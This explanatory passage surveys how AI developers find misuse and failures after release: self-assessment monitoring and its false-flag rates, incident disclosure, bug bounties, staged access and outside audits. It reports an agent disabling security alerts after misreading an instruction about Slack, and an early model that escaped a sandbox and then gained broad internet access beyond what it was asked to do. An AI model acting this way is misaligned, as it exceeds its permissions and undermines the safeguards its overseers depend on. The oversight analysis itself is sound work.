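*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, a hidden instruction asks Claude to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. With Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

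The method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones, so reviewers depend heavily on the urgency score. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it would not fall if both overlooked some kind of misuse. A developer can't monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

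Real use can also reveal mistakes that testers would struggle to think of. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the security alerts that also went through Slack, and switched them off. OpenAI warns that such observations depend on how its staff use the models and so may not predict what happens elsewhere.

When a company publishes an incident, others can look for the same problem. Anthropic found its three break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one. But companies mostly choose what to publish and when. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic says the cases in its misuse reports are the most notable, not typical, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating how common misuse is.

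Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses, but those people look for whatever earns the reward. Anthropic's bounty for its constitutional classifiers paid for jailbreaks that extracted answers about weapons, so it gave no one a reason to study other risks, such as how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

Staged access gives a developer time to learn from a smaller group. Anthropic initially limited the release of its Mythos model after alarming results in testing. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that in one of those tests, a researcher urged an early version to escape a sandbox and send a message. It succeeded, then went further than asked and gained broad internet access. A limited release can give selected defenders a head start, but everyone else goes without the model. Willison sees Hugging Face's trouble with the filters as the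 strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

Outside auditors can check a developer's account against evidence that the public never sees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that METR's report quoted the models' own reasoning, while OpenAI's quoted almost none of it. An auditor still depends on the company for access, and readers have to trust the auditor's judgement of evidence they can't inspect.

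Most of this work targets misuse and dangerous behaviour, and a monitor that judges one conversation at a time could easily miss demographic bias. A developer could instead audit a large sample of pictures from ordinary requests, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Unlike an audit with invented prompts, this would show what people see when they ask for pictures in their own words.
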